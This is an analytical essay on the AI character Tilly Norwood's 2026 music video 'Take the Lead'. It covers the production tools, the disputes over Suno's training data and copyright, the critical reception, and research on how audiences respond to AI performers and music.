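Viewers complained about visual faults in the video, and the way it was made explains several of them. Norwood's voice and face came from different systems. Suno generated only the audio, and van der Velden presumably mimed to it afterwards. She may have been slightly late on a word, or the capture software may have missed her lips closing for a "b" or a "p", which can last only a couple of frames. The video model also had to fill in whatever the capture recorded poorly, especially the tongue and teeth. If the reference picture shows Norwood with her mouth closed, the model has no teeth to copy and generates a different set for each clip. People are very good at reading faces, so they notice even small errors.

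Lettering fails for a different reason. PetaPixel pointed out garbled text in the video and illustrated it with the newspaper front page, although the large headline there is legible. AI video typically garbles small text more than large text. A video model learns what a printed page generally looks like but learns little about spelling. It also usually works on a compressed version of the image, in which small letters almost disappear. When it fills the detail back in, it produces marks that resemble letters. Misspelled words are easier to notice than mistakes in a generated cloud, which can differ from every real cloud and still look right. Large letters survive the compression better, and an editor can also add a headline afterwards.

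Keeping Norwood's face the same from shot to shot is harder still. Veo 3, one of the tools behind the sketch, produced clips of up to eight seconds. At that length, the video's four minutes and 16 seconds would take at least 32 clips, and probably took far more, because music videos cut quickly. The model starts each clip from fresh noise and carries nothing over from the last one. A reference picture taken from the front doesn't show the profile, so the model has to fill it in, and the nose, freckles or apparent age can change. The problem grows when a team combines several models. For a later and longer project, IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) described the trick as creating the illusion that there is only one Tilly.

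One common remedy is to train a model further on pictures of the character. Van der Velden has written that her company trained no systems to create Norwood. If she meant that literally, and it was still true when the video was made, the company did not use this remedy. The other remedies are to supply more reference pictures and to discard the clips that fail.

Sorting usable clips from failed ones takes a lot of work. According to *AI Video Goes Mainstream*, the studio Genre.ai generated 300 to 400 clips for an advertisement in 2025 and kept 15, or one in every 20 to 27. At that rate, even 32 usable clips would have taken Particle6 between 640 and 850 attempts. Newer models and performance capture may have improved the odds considerably. Still, somebody had to watch all the failed clips, and the team either missed or accepted the faults that remained.

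### The "18 real humans"

Particle6's press release listed eleven jobs. Nine also exist on ordinary productions: actor, director, editor, comedy writer, executive producer, costume designer, production designer, production co-ordinator and production assistant. The other two, creative prompter and creative technologist, work with the AI tools. The company introduced the list with "such as", so there may have been other jobs, and it did not explain how the 18 people were divided among them. The opening notice, as quoted by Futurism, mentions costume designers and prompters in the plural, so more than one person may have done some of the jobs.

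A prompter writes and revises the descriptions given to the tools, and a creative technologist presumably gets the tools to work together. The costume designer decided what Norwood would wear, but nobody had to sew or fit the clothes. The list has no camera operators, lighting crew, make-up artists, dancers or extras. Some may have worked on the day van der Velden performed, but a stadium concert with a real crowd would have needed many more.

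The figure of 18 is a headcount, so somebody who helped for an afternoon counts as much as somebody who spent two months on the video. Judging whether AI saved or created labour would require the number of paid days and the wages, both for this video and for a comparable one made without AI. Particle6 has published none of these figures.

Whether AI replaced workers also depends on what the company would have done without it. If it would have filmed a singer on London rooftops and in a packed stadium, and paid animators to add the dolphins and the airliner, AI replaced the work of dozens of people, possibly hundreds. But a small company promoting an AI character would hardly have paid for that. Without the tools there would probably have been no video, and in that case 18 people gained some work. Van der Velden made the same argument about underfunded films to The Ankler.

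That argument is reasonable for projects that nobody would fund otherwise, but it does not apply to clients who could afford a conventional crew and prefer to spend less. Particle6 also seeks such clients. Its website advertises AI-assisted crash and destruction scenes "at a fraction of the traditional cost". Much of that traditional cost is pay for stunt performers, riggers and effects artists, so some of the saving comes from hiring fewer of them.

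The credits also leave out everyone whose recorded work taught the software to sing and to draw faces.

### What the tools learned from

Van der Velden says Particle6 took nothing from any actor. Marsmag's newsletter essay *'AI Is Not the Enemy!' AI Avatar Begs for Acceptance* collected her statements. In Variety she wrote that the team had made Norwood with publicly available tools, "without referencing or training on the work of any specific performer". She added that "we didn't train any systems to create Tilly". In February 2026 she told the New York Post that people wrongly imagine her team training Norwood on actors, and that it uses public systems "trained on publicly available data".

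Her account of what her own team did may well be true, and nobody has produced evidence against it. But it does not address SAG-AFTRA's complaint about how other companies trained the tools. Anyone can access "publicly available" data, such as a film clip on YouTube, but its owners have not necessarily agreed to this use of it. The word "specific" in her Variety statement also matters, because a model trained on a vast number of performers need not refer to any one of them.

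Van der Velden has more or less described this herself. She told TVBEurope that the tools create a face using "billions and billions" of pieces of data, from which a neural network learns how a female face is shaped. Pictures of real women must make up a good part of that data. She could argue that each woman's influence on Norwood's face is minuscule, and that human actors also learn by watching other people. Her critics can reply that actors don't study films by copying millions of them onto a server, and that a technology company sells the result of that copying to producers who might otherwise have hired one of the women.

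In the same interview, Van der Velden said that copyright protects all of Norwood's images, videos and voice, even though her team made them with publicly available software. She said that anyone who uploads a picture of Norwood to Veo 3 as a reference is using a copyrighted image. Copying one particular character is different from learning from countless faces, and that difference may well matter to a court, though it might matter less to an actress whose photographs helped train the model. Van der Velden's copyright claim is also less secure than she suggested, because American law protects only what a human author contributed.

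Typing original lyrics into Suno does not break the rule she described in Variety, which forbids her staff to refer to copyrighted material or to upload unlicensed content to open systems. But she also described a broader goal of innovating with AI "while respecting intellectual property", and Suno was an odd choice for a company with that goal. So marsmag was partly right to argue that by using Suno she appeared to be indirectly breaking her own pledge on intellectual property.

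By March 2026, the record companies' first lawsuit against Suno was almost two years old. In its answer to that suit, Suno had already admitted training its program on "tens of millions" of recordings, which "presumably" included the record companies' own, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future of AI*. The makers of the leading video tools have disclosed much less about their training data. Suno is the only tool that Particle6 named, and the one for which the critics have the best evidence.

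### The cases against Suno

The three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno in Boston in June 2024 over 560 recordings. Warner settled in November 2025 and licensed its music to Suno. Universal and Sony continued the case, and their licensing talks with Suno have reportedly stalled, according to Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Sony seek to add 61000 copyrighted works to Suno lawsuit*.

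The dispute has since grown. The companies searched Suno's training data with audio-fingerprinting software and asked the court to add about 61,000 recordings to the case. The judge thought these belonged in a parallel case, so Universal and Sony filed one on 18 September 2026 over 60,202 recordings, as PayAuthors' *Universal and Sony labels file a second suit against Suno* (2026) reports. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, which puts the theoretical maximum in the second case at about $9 billion. Investors had recently valued Suno at $5.4 billion.

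Suno has admitted that it took audio from YouTube with a downloading program called YT-DLP. Its main defence is fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent. Suno argues that any copying took place out of public view and served to make a new product. It relies on two rulings in which California judges found that training AI on books was fair use. The record companies reply that Suno's songs compete with the recordings it trained on. This argument is stronger in music than in the book case against Anthropic, where the judge stressed that the AI's output did not resemble the books. The companies also claim that Suno illegally got around YouTube's protection against downloading, and Suno disputes their right to bring that claim.

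On 30 October, Suno asked the court to pause the second case until it rules on fair use in the first. The same day, the judge moved the deadline for motions that could settle the fair use question to 22 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026).

On 31 July 2026, the Munich Regional Court found that Suno had infringed the copyright in songs represented by GEMA, the German licensing society, according to DW's *German court rules that AI music firm violated copyrights* (2026). The case concerned six songs, and both sides accepted that Suno had trained on them. The court ordered Suno to stop using them, disclose its revenue from the infringements and pay damages, but the judgment was not yet enforceable when JUVE Patent's *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* described it. The judges also considered American fair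 use and did not accept it as an excuse. They held that the model itself contains copies of the songs, because users can get the originals back out of it, and compared it to an MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). American courts do not have to follow this reasoning.

Licensing societies in Denmark and Canada have also sued, as has the publisher Round Hill Music, which puts its damages at around $1 billion. The singer-songwriter Jason Isbell and three other artists have proposed a class action over the use of their names and likenesses. In November 2026, groups that own rights to the music of Elvis Presley and Eminem sued too, according to Chen (2026), in *Suno AI music generator sued again for copyright infringement*.

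These cases concern the kind of model that made "Take the Lead", but none is about the song itself, and the defendant is Suno, not its customers. On 9 September 2026, Suno launched a new generation of models, v6, with Warner and two other music companies as partners, and retired all its earlier models. Suno says it trained v6 from scratch on licensed music and on data about which versions of songs users preferred, without any data from Universal or Sony (Music Business Worldwide, *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music*, 2026). Universal and Sony dispute this and argue that Suno found a roundabout way to train v6 on unlicensed music (Campbell, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, 2026).

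If Suno's account is right, a song that Particle6 made with v6 would come much closer to van der Velden's standard than "Take the Lead" does, but it might still not satisfy the performers. According to KSL's *Suno releases new AI music models in partnership with Warner Music, BMG*, Suno's chief executive has promised future products in which artists can choose to take part and get paid. But the existing licences are deals with companies, and the money does not automatically reach the people who played and sang. In June 2026, the American Federation of Musicians sued Warner and Universal over their AI settlement money, according to Tech Times' *Musicians Sue Warner and Universal Over AI Settlement Money* (2026).

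## How critics and viewers received the video

Most reviewers of "Take the Lead" in March 2026 cared more about how the song sounded than about how Suno had learned to make songs. Amanda Silberling of TechCrunch called it "the worst song I've ever heard", as Creative Bloq reported. Tangermann made the same claim about the video in Futurism. The music critic Gioia (2026) reviewed it on the day of its release in *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Drops a Video*, calling it "cringe on steroids" and saying everybody shared that opinion.

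Nearly everyone disliked the video, but the superlatives reveal little, especially as some reviewers had disliked Norwood long before she sang. Lance Ulanoff of TechRadar had already argued that no amount of casting could make her human, and Film Stories had urged its readers to fight back against "creepy AI actors". The more useful criticisms are specific complaints about the song, the visual faults, the message to actors and the singer's claim to be human. Better technology would fix some of these much more easily than others.

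### The song

Several reviewers disliked the voice. Tangermann found it highly processed and uncanny, Ulanoff thought it sounded auto-tuned, and TheWrap's review described the tinny quality that AI-generated songs tend to have. Others objected to the style. McNamara wrote in the Los Angeles Times article *Tilly Norwood music video is so bad* that Norwood sang with the longing of an algorithm marked "Disney princess: Big song". The Film Stories review also compared the style to Disney's, and to that of a theatre very far from Broadway.

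Natalie Fear of Creative Bloq was unusual in admitting that the song has elements of a moving one, such as emotive chord changes and a choir. These made her like it less, because she heard them as a machine appropriating emotion.

Critics also disliked the lyrics. Merkel, in *"Take the Lead" by Tilly Norwood Lowers the Bar for AI Entertainment*, described them as vague inspiration mixed with slogans from AI advertising. One couplet, which rhymes "creation's crown" with "both up and down", is hard to understand. Tangermann and Gizmodo suspected that a chatbot had written the lyrics, but their only evidence was the lyrics themselves, which a person could also have written.

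Later versions of the software usually fix defects like a tinny voice, but a capable songwriter could have improved the lyrics in March 2026 without better software. The journalist Michael Hobbes, whom Tangermann quoted, objected more broadly that he had seen AI art that looked real but never any that was good. Better sound quality would not answer that objection. However, Hobbes can only judge works he knows to be AI-generated, so he would not have counted any he enjoyed without realizing that AI had made them.

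Ulanoff also asked two chatbots to rate the release, and their ratings were more favourable. Google's Gemini called it "technically flawless" and gave it four stars as a technology demonstration but three as a pop song. ChatGPT compared it to a polished Spotify track and said that AI models learn from thousands of such tracks. It isn't clear that either program had analysed the recording, and Gemini can hardly have examined the video closely. But ChatGPT's explanation helps to account for the complaint that the song is generic, since software that learns what pop songs have in common tends to reproduce those shared features.

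### Visual faults

McNamara found the lip-sync poor enough to reassure actors about their jobs. Ulanoff noticed that Norwood sings without blinking and visibly inhales during her last big note. The inhalation is probably there because van der Velden had to breathe while she mimed and Suno's voice did not.

PetaPixel, a photography site, mostly described the release. Its only judgements were the word "dreadful" in the headline and a remark that the song would win no awards, though it also pointed out the garbled text. Merkel found a more embarrassing example of this than the newspaper did, a shot of Grauman's Chinese Theatre in Los Angeles with the spelling "CHNESSE". Merkel also complained that Norwood's face changes slightly between shots, as does the number of her freckles.

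Merkel granted that Norwood looks basically natural when she walks and jumps, that the locations are recognizable, and that the message is more or less coherent, but was unimpressed because *Toy Story* had managed as much in 1995. The comparison is fair as a judgement of quality, but it leaves out speed and cost, which are what AI mainly offers a producer; *Toy Story* took a large team several years.

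Better software would remove most of these faults, and viewers had already seen impressive examples of it. TheWrap mentioned a recent "scary-real" clip of Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise in a fist fight, which one user had quickly generated with ByteDance's Seedance 2.0. A short fight is easier to get right than four minutes of a woman singing to the camera, but "Take the Lead" was supposed to show off the latest technology, and clips like that one made it look dated.

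Some of the blame belongs to the people who used the software. The misspelled sign is on screen for about a second, and Merkel took it as proof that the makers did not care about details, though they may have missed it. An editor could have covered it with ordinary software. Van der Velden had somewhat invited this criticism by saying, in a statement carried by PetaPixel, that great AI content always takes "taste, direction, judgment and time".

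### The message to actors

Popverse's *AI "actress" Tilly Norwood releases music video shaming actors for hating AI* (2026) angrily described a company using its character to shame actors into accepting a technology meant to replace them. It noted that actors had gone on strike three years earlier, partly over AI. Popverse objected even more strongly to the first verse, in which Norwood complains that people overlook the humans behind the code. It interpreted this as the makers of AI asking for sympathy from the people whose jobs they threatened.

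Mouriquand called the song "audio poison" in his review for Euronews and described its content as insipid but alarming propaganda. Gioia compared the song to the *Internationale*, the socialist anthem, rewritten for venture capitalists. McNamara expected the appeal to backfire. She compared it to the actor Timothée Chalamet's dismissive remarks about opera and ballet, which had mainly shown how many devoted fans those arts have.

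Gizmodo argued more simply that if AI were great, nobody would need to insist that it is. This is wrong as a general rule, since companies advertise good products too, but the argument is stronger here because viewers can judge a performance for themselves. If Norwood had appeared in a comedy that people loved, van der Velden would hardly have needed a song about how useful AI is to actors.

Better technology would not make the video's warning to actors about falling behind more welcome. Actors can laugh it off while Norwood's freckles visibly move around. If she looked flawless, the warning would be much more frightening, because her appearance would be evidence that producers had an alternative to human actors.

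Film Stories asked why a company that still needed 18 people did not film the video with a real performer. Tangermann similarly wondered what those 18 people could have made in the real world. They could not have afforded the stadium or the airliner, but they might well have made a funnier video on a London rooftop. Better tools would weaken the objection by letting fewer people make the same video.

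### Norwood's claim to be human

Reviewers most often ridiculed a line near the end, in which Norwood sings that she is "still human". Mouriquand found it stomach-churning and objected to her addressing actors as if she were their equal. The New World's *AI actress Tilly is pointless and silly* responded that she was fake and not human.

McNamara heard the line slightly differently, as "I'm a human". That is a stronger claim, and it lacks the word that best supports the generous reading that humans are still involved despite all the software. McNamara did recognize the 18 people in the opening notice as the line's "subtext". But she also recalled that van der Velden, in a statement the previous September, had called Norwood a creative work and not a replacement for a human being. The video seemed to her to contradict that.

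McNamara's main argument concerns the scenes in which Norwood poses for selfies, signs autographs and sings to an enormous crowd. Every one of them reminded her that an AI character can do none of these things. She compared Norwood to Charlie McCarthy, the dummy of the American ventriloquist Edgar Bergen. She wrote that it would be absurd to imagine Charlie having a career and an agent separate from Bergen, and that audiences could at least see Charlie in person.

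One could object that most people know film stars only from the screen, just as they would know Norwood. McNamara answers that they also know a star is a real person, who ages and trips on the way to collect an Oscar. This seems right about stars, whose lives people follow, but less convincing about the many actors whose names the audience never learns.

Fear objected that the song contradicts itself. It presents Norwood as human, or at least as the sum of 18 humans, while also presenting AI as superior to ordinary human craft. More realistic visuals would only sharpen this contradiction, because viewers would find it harder to see that the claim about her humanity is false. Van der Velden could have made that claim much truer by singing the song herself, which requires no new technology.

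### The case for the video

heise online's *Tilly Norwood's first song* came to a very different conclusion, calling the video astonishingly quirky, funny and clever. The German technology site published the review in its column for internet oddities. The reviewer agreed with McNamara that the song belongs in the world of Disney princesses, with some radio pop added, but thought that neither song nor video was merely shallow. In this reading, the exaggerated kitsch is deliberate, and so is the artificial look of London at sunset.

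The reviewer's favourite scene shows Norwood at a computer, struggling to select every picture of a bicycle in a test that websites use to keep out bots. It is a good joke, and it bears directly on the complaint about her humanity, because viewers can hardly be expected to take "still human" at face value when they see her fail this test. Neither McNamara nor Mouriquand mentioned the scene.

The reviewer found the notice about unharmed flamingos flat and worn out, which is some evidence that they were not simply determined to like the video. They also pointed out that Tilly Norwood would not exist without AI models, which in turn depend on human-made content.

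Particle6's publicity partly supports this reading. The company billed the release as a "musical comedy video", and the "Tilly Air" name on an airliner is clearly deliberate. But in the same headline it promised to showcase "latest AI developments", so it probably didn't intend the misspelled sign or the changing freckles as jokes. The reviewer treated the glitches in Norwood's face as part of the absurdity, but they are more likely to be ordinary faults that happen to suit a silly video.

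heise online concluded that making a music video is a smarter way to deal with AI than wanting to ban everything. This is a little unfair to the video's opponents. SAG-AFTRA had said it opposed replacing performers, but the rule it invoked required companies to give notice and bargain. Viewers can also find the bicycle scene funny and still think actors have a point.

One other publication liked the release. Resident's *Take the Lead* (2026), from early April, praised Norwood's humour and said she resonates because of the humanity embedded in the technology. The article closely matches the company's own account and expresses no reservations, so it carries much less weight than the German review.

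### Views and comments

Gizmodo counted just over 4,000 YouTube views four hours after the upload on 10 March. Later that week, shortly before the Oscars, the video had passed 22,000 views, according to C21Media's *New Particle6 video starring much-maligned AI actress Tilly Norwood slated by viewers*. Film Stories recorded 22,544 at about the same time. The count had reached 237,000 by mid-May at the latest, when Merkel's review was online.

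About nine tenths of those views therefore came after the first few days. Gizmodo and Film Stories took the early figures as signs of Norwood's unpopularity, but those figures understated how many people would eventually watch. Merkel still thought 237,000 views was a poor result and concluded that Norwood did not have what it takes. That total would be excellent for an unknown singer's first song, but it is modest for a character who had been in the news around the world for six months.

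The view count doesn't measure how many people liked the video. It records plays, so one person can add several, and someone who watches in disgust adds as much as a fan. Film Stories made this point about what it called hate-watching. The reviews probably raised the number, because several embedded the video and YouTube normally counts plays on other sites. YouTube no longer shows the public how many viewers clicked "dislike". Figures on how long people watched and whether they came back would be more informative, but YouTube gives those only to the channel's owner.

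Subscriptions are slightly better evidence of interest, since subscribers ask to see more. Norwood's YouTube channel had 3,730 subscribers when Film Stories checked. Gizmodo found three followers on TikTok and nearly 90,000 on Instagram, and remarked that the character attracted headlines much more easily than an audience. The Instagram figure is ambiguous because the account had passed 50,000 followers within a week of the Zurich announcement, when many people were looking her up out of anger or curiosity.

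Viewers' comments were overwhelmingly hostile. C21Media quoted one viewer who felt "simultaneously nauseous and furious", and another who wrote that Skynet, the murderous computer system in the *Terminator* films, had at least been honest about trying to erase humanity. Film Stories cited another who thought the song made Rebecca Black's "Friday", a much-mocked 2011 pop song, look like a masterpiece.

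Some commenters objected to the AI industry's use of resources rather than to the song. One wrote in Film Stories' favourite comment section that cheaper computer memory would be preferable to content like this, and The New World quoted another who would rather have a healthy water supply.

Journalists picked the most quotable comments, and sometimes the same ones. Gioia put the Skynet joke under his headline, and both C21Media and The New World quoted the viewer who called the video the most offensive thing they had seen in a long time. C21Media left out the start of that comment, where the viewer said they meant "no disrespect" to anyone who had put effort into the video.

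Gizmodo counted around 80 comments when the video had 4,000 views, or one for every 50 views. People with strong feelings are more likely to comment, and many of the commenters had probably just read an article criticizing the video. The comments therefore show that the video angered a lot of people and that hardly anyone defended it, but not what most viewers thought. Those who didn't comment may well have had no strong opinion.

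### Van der Velden's answers

Van der Velden did not dispute the reviews in detail. She complained that people took Norwood too seriously. Good Morning America reported that she told ABC News she was enjoying presenting Norwood to the public. In her prepared statement, she called the character a way to test what AI can do creatively and said it was not meant to take anyone's job.

She gave a fuller answer to TheWrap on 13 March, three days after the release. She argued that art is supposed to make people feel something and that Norwood had plainly done so. "It might be hatred, but it's still an emotion," she said. She also described the character as a product of everyone's fear of AI. She kept to this position after later criticism. In July, according to CP24's *Creator defends AI actor Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026), she was glad that Norwood was entertaining people "whether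 it's positively or negatively".

Art can succeed by upsetting people, but if hatred itself counts as success, then only indifference counts as failure, and any bad song that gets enough attention is a success. The video was also meant to persuade. The press release described the song as a call for actors everywhere to embrace AI as their "next creative superpower". The reception was discouraging for that aim, and C21Media concluded that the attempt at persuasion seemed to have backfired.

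Van der Velden acknowledged to TheWrap that the early videos of Norwood had been pretty rough. According to TheWrap, the anger of 2025 subsided partly because this roughness meant the character no longer looked like much of a threat, and partly because the studios had found a more alarming threat in Seedance.

Van der Velden told TheWrap about death threats, which had begun before the music video. The Express Tribune (2026) reported in early March that they had followed Norwood's introduction in 2025. By February van der Velden had been in contact with the police, according to GMX's *Tilly Norwood's creator gets death threats*. She found it interesting that people who saw no humanity behind the character would "go after the human behind it".

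Van der Velden's most substantial answer was to change how she described Norwood. TheWrap reported that she had backed away from the idea of a fully "independent" actor and now saw the character as a sort of avatar, whose expressions and movements she would supply herself, as she had in the video. In November, van der Velden had still expected Norwood to act on her own soon.

The new description deals with some of the criticism. If Norwood is a costume that van der Velden wears, van der Velden would agree with McNamara's comparison with a ventriloquist's dummy, so it is no longer an objection. The line about being human also becomes easier to defend. But there is less reason to call Norwood an actor, or to look for an agent to represent her instead of the woman who plays her. In its press release for "Take the Lead", issued three days before the interview, the company still called Norwood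 "the world's first AI actor".

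## What the reception shows about audiences and AI performers

The video led Mary McNamara to reassure actors at every level that AI would not replace them "any time soon". Her main reasons were that AI could not yet lip-sync properly, let alone act, and that an AI performer exists only on a screen, so it can never meet fans or play to a live crowd. She also argued that audiences care about actors as people, and she expected this to hold even against a more convincing character than Norwood. Lance Ulanoff was similarly reassured by the video in his TechRadar review, but its headline added "for now".

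### One bad video

One bad clip is weak evidence that software can't produce a convincing one, because the fault may lie with the tool, the budget or the people using it. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 had already produced the fight between Brad Pitt and Tom Cruise, which the studios took seriously enough to send cease-and-desist orders, according to TheWrap. "Take the Lead" was also a poor test of a fully synthetic actor, since van der Velden supplied the movements. Some of what critics disliked in Norwood's acting may have been van der Velden's acting, or a bad copy of it.

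McNamara could have found better evidence for her view elsewhere. The Markup's *Our video tests prove generative AI still sucks at dancing* (2026) appeared in January, seven weeks before the video. Guy Ronen, chief operating officer of the AI startup Arcana Labs, told TheWrap in March that the technology still struggled with live action, particularly the nuances of an actor's performance. As an AI executive, he had little reason to exaggerate the problem. But this evidence is about the tools of early 2026, so it is much better evidence that AI can't perform well yet than that it never will.

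### Appearing in person

Virtual performers have drawn live audiences for years. Hatsune Miku, a virtual singer, began in 2007 as the mascot of a Japanese singing-voice program. At her concerts, a human band plays beside her projected image for thousands of fans, and in 2024 she performed at the Coachella festival in California. In London, digital versions of the four members of ABBA have performed with a live band since 2022.

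These shows prove that a performer can fill a hall without a body, but not that anybody would buy a ticket to see Norwood. Miku's voice comes from recordings of the actress Saki Fujita, and human musicians, many of them fans, write her songs. ABBA's audience had loved the real people for decades. Miku's fans also complained in 2024 when her North American tour showed her on an ordinary flat screen. They care about the illusion that she is in the room, which McNamara might fairly cite in support of her argument.

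Her argument is also much stronger for stage actors than for screen actors. A film star has to attend premieres and talk shows, but an actor who plays a receptionist in one scene does not.

Even fame may not require a body. The computer-generated influencer Lil Miquela had 2.3 million followers on Instagram and 3.3 million on TikTok when TheWrap wrote about AI actors in March 2026. McNamara accepted that animated characters can connect deeply with audiences and that Instagram fame is real, but she saw no star power in Norwood.

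### The survey behind the 56 percent

The best-known figure on audiences and AI actors comes from National Research Group and TheWrap's *2026 In the Frame* (2026). National Research Group, which studies entertainment audiences, surveyed 3,500 American entertainment consumers aged 13 to 64 in November 2025. This was two months after the Zurich claim and four months before the video, so the answers cannot be a reaction to the song.

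The company asked when AI actors would give a performance "comparable in quality to that of a human". Of those who answered, 56 percent chose "never" and 7 percent said AI actors were already as good. Another 25 percent expected it to happen at some point, and 12 percent didn't know.

This is a forecast about technology by people with no special knowledge of it, and it doesn't measure what they would watch. Someone who thinks AI will never match a great actor may still enjoy an AI character in a silly comedy, and someone who expects AI to match human actors may refuse to watch it on principle.

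In the same survey, National Research Group and TheWrap asked which of twelve uses of generative AI in film and television were acceptable. An AI playing a main character came last, with 64 percent against it and 24 percent in favour. But 52 percent accepted AI-generated stunt doubles and 51 percent AI-generated extras in crowd scenes. McNamara's reassurance is weakest for human stunt doubles and extras, since about half of those surveyed would accept their replacement.

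What people say in surveys can differ from what they do. Several AI music acts had already found listeners, even though survey respondents were less receptive to AI in music than in film. When asked about a film made partly by AI, 36 percent said this would make them less interested and 28 percent said more interested. For an album, the figures were 40 and 15 percent.

Attitudes had not clearly softened by the following summer. Luminate's *AI & Media* (July 2026), based on an American survey, reported that audiences were most uncomfortable when content is entirely AI-generated or when AI replaces a human performance. Views differed widely by age, with the sharpest divisions among young people.

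### Whether listeners can recognize AI music

In October 2025 the polling company Ipsos played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries for the French streaming service Deezer and asked which were entirely AI-generated. Deezer (2025) announced that 97 percent had failed. TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can’t tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025) adds that all three were rock samples, two made by AI and one from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy.

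The 97 percent figure is less decisive than it sounds. Deezer's announcement gives no results for individual tracks, and "failed" probably means getting at least one of them wrong. Someone guessing at random would get all three right one time in eight, or about 12 percent of the time, but only 3 percent of listeners did. These particular tracks therefore probably misled listeners, and a different three might have given a very different result. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (2026) names hand-picked tracks as a possible source of bias in listening tests. Deezer also promotes its own software for detecting AI music, so it benefits from reports that people can't detect it themselves.

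Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of Humanity*, ran a more careful test. They collected songs that Suno users had posted on Reddit, paired them with songs by independent human artists, and asked listeners which song in each pair was AI-made. They kept the answers of 308 people who had passed an attention check and knew none of the songs. When the researchers had paired the songs at random, listeners who picked one of the two were right 53 percent of the time, which is no better than guessing. When the two songs sounded alike, they were right 66 percent of the time, and 75 percent if the songs had lyrics. (These figures leave out the 43 percent of answers in which people said "both", "neither" or "can't tell".)

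Listeners mentioned the vocals more than anything else when they explained their choices. This fits the reviewers' complaints about Norwood's tinny, processed voice. But the reviewers already knew she was AI-generated, so only a blind test of "Take the Lead" could show how many people would have taken it for an ordinary pop song.

### What an AI label changes

Researchers can test how beliefs about who made a piece of music affect listeners by playing everyone the same recording and telling some that AI made it and others that a human did. Wu and Holmes (2026), in *Is there a "mind" behind the music?*, did this with 300 Americans and eight short piano pieces, four by human composers and four by AI. People imagined a story for 57 percent of the pieces labelled "human" and 50 percent of those labelled "AI", regardless of who had composed them. The stories were also slightly less engaging under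 the AI label (3.23 versus 3.42 on a six-point scale). Wu and Holmes suspect that people hear less intention in music when they think no mind is behind it. Their explanation is close to McNamara's point about actors, but the labels had only a small effect.

Stammer, Strauss and Knees (2025), in *Perception of AI-Generated Music*, played AI-made excerpts to 178 people. Those who believed they were hearing film soundtracks gave them an average of 3.18 out of 5, while those who knew that AI had made them gave 2.88. People who were told that the music was a mixture of human and AI work gave 2.87, so knowing that AI had made it did not lower ratings compared with being unsure. The "soundtrack" label may also have raised ratings by itself. Once the researchers took listeners' personalities and general attitudes to AI into account, the labels no longer had a statistically significant effect.

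Stammer and colleagues found that the choice of software affected listeners' ratings more than the label did. Listeners rated Suno's excerpts about 0.6 points higher than those from a rival program, roughly twice the gap between the "soundtrack" and "AI" labels. An AI label alone may therefore not protect human performers, because a better product could offset the label's effect on ratings.

Some experiments found no penalty for music labelled as AI-made. *An "AI" label fails to trigger negative bias in new pop music* (Hedrih, 2025) describes a study in Singapore in which AI-made pop songs aroused more positive emotions when the researchers labelled them as AI-made. The final sample was only 64 people. *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music* (He and Sun, 2026) reviewed 18 listener studies and concluded that AI labels often, but not always, lower people's opinion of music. In the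 reviewed study that comes closest to testing an AI performer, 120 participants saw piano performances with identical sound and liked them less when they believed that an AI was playing.

Labels may affect what people do in public more than what they enjoy. Andrew Edelblum and Joshua Poe found that 88 percent of consumers preferred human-made music in the abstract (*Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play*, University of Dayton, 2026). After listening for a minute, people rated the same AI-generated song just as highly whether or not it was labeled human-made. But even those who enjoyed the AI music were 15 to 25 percent less willing to endorse it.

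Willingness to pay shows a similar split. ProMarket's *Consumers prefer AI music until they're told it's AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI label did not lower the ratings of electronic dance music. But Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI* reports that in the same group's research, people were willing to pay less for AI music once they knew its origin, an effect that came mainly from pop listeners.

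When art has no label, people decide for themselves whether a human or AI made it. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 pictures was human-made or AI-made and then named a favourite. The 9,152 people who had judged their own favourite were 22 percentage points more likely to call a picture human-made if it was their favourite. This was just as true when the favourite was AI-made. Even among the people most hostile to AI art, 47 percent chose an AI-made picture as their favourite.

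None of this research tested a character with a name, a face and a publicity campaign. He and Sun point out that most studies measure immediate reactions to short excerpts, which reveal little about lasting attachment to a performer. McNamara's argument about stars depends on that attachment, so these experiments neither confirm nor refute it.

### AI acts that found listeners

The Velvet Sundown, a soft-rock "band", had around a million monthly listeners on Spotify in 2025 before people found out that its songs and pictures were AI-generated, according to The Jerusalem Post. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, topped a Billboard chart that November with "Walk My Walk". National Research Group and TheWrap cite that song as evidence that Americans do not oppose AI-generated media in principle. Xania Monet, an R&B singer, reached a Billboard radio chart the same autumn. Telisha Jones, a Mississippi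 poet, writes Monet's lyrics and turns them into songs with Suno, the service that Particle6 used.

These successes are real but smaller than they sound. Breaking Rust's chart counted only paid downloads of country songs, and so few people still buy downloads that a few thousand sales can be enough for first place. A handful of buyers would have less influence on Monet's chart, but it measures what radio stations choose to play. Spotify counts someone as a monthly listener after one song, even if it came up in a playlist.

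Some streams don't come from people. Deezer said in November 2025 that up to 70 percent of the streams of fully AI-generated tracks on its service were fraudulent, and *Dream machine* (2026) quotes a later figure of up to 85 percent for the year. These figures are a reason for caution with streaming totals, though they are not evidence that any of these three acts cheated.

AI songs that find an audience are also rare. AI-generated tracks made up 34 percent of the music delivered to Deezer each day but only about 0.5 percent of streams. By May 2026, their share of deliveries had risen to 44 percent, or 75,000 tracks a day, according to Music Business Worldwide. Most AI songs probably fail because nobody notices them, but Norwood's failed despite international press coverage.

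### Whether the advocacy was the problem

Audiences may mind AI music less than being lectured about AI. Breaking Rust had a hit with a song that does not promote AI. Monet's success also suggests that openness about AI does not necessarily put audiences off, since Jones's use of it was public knowledge.

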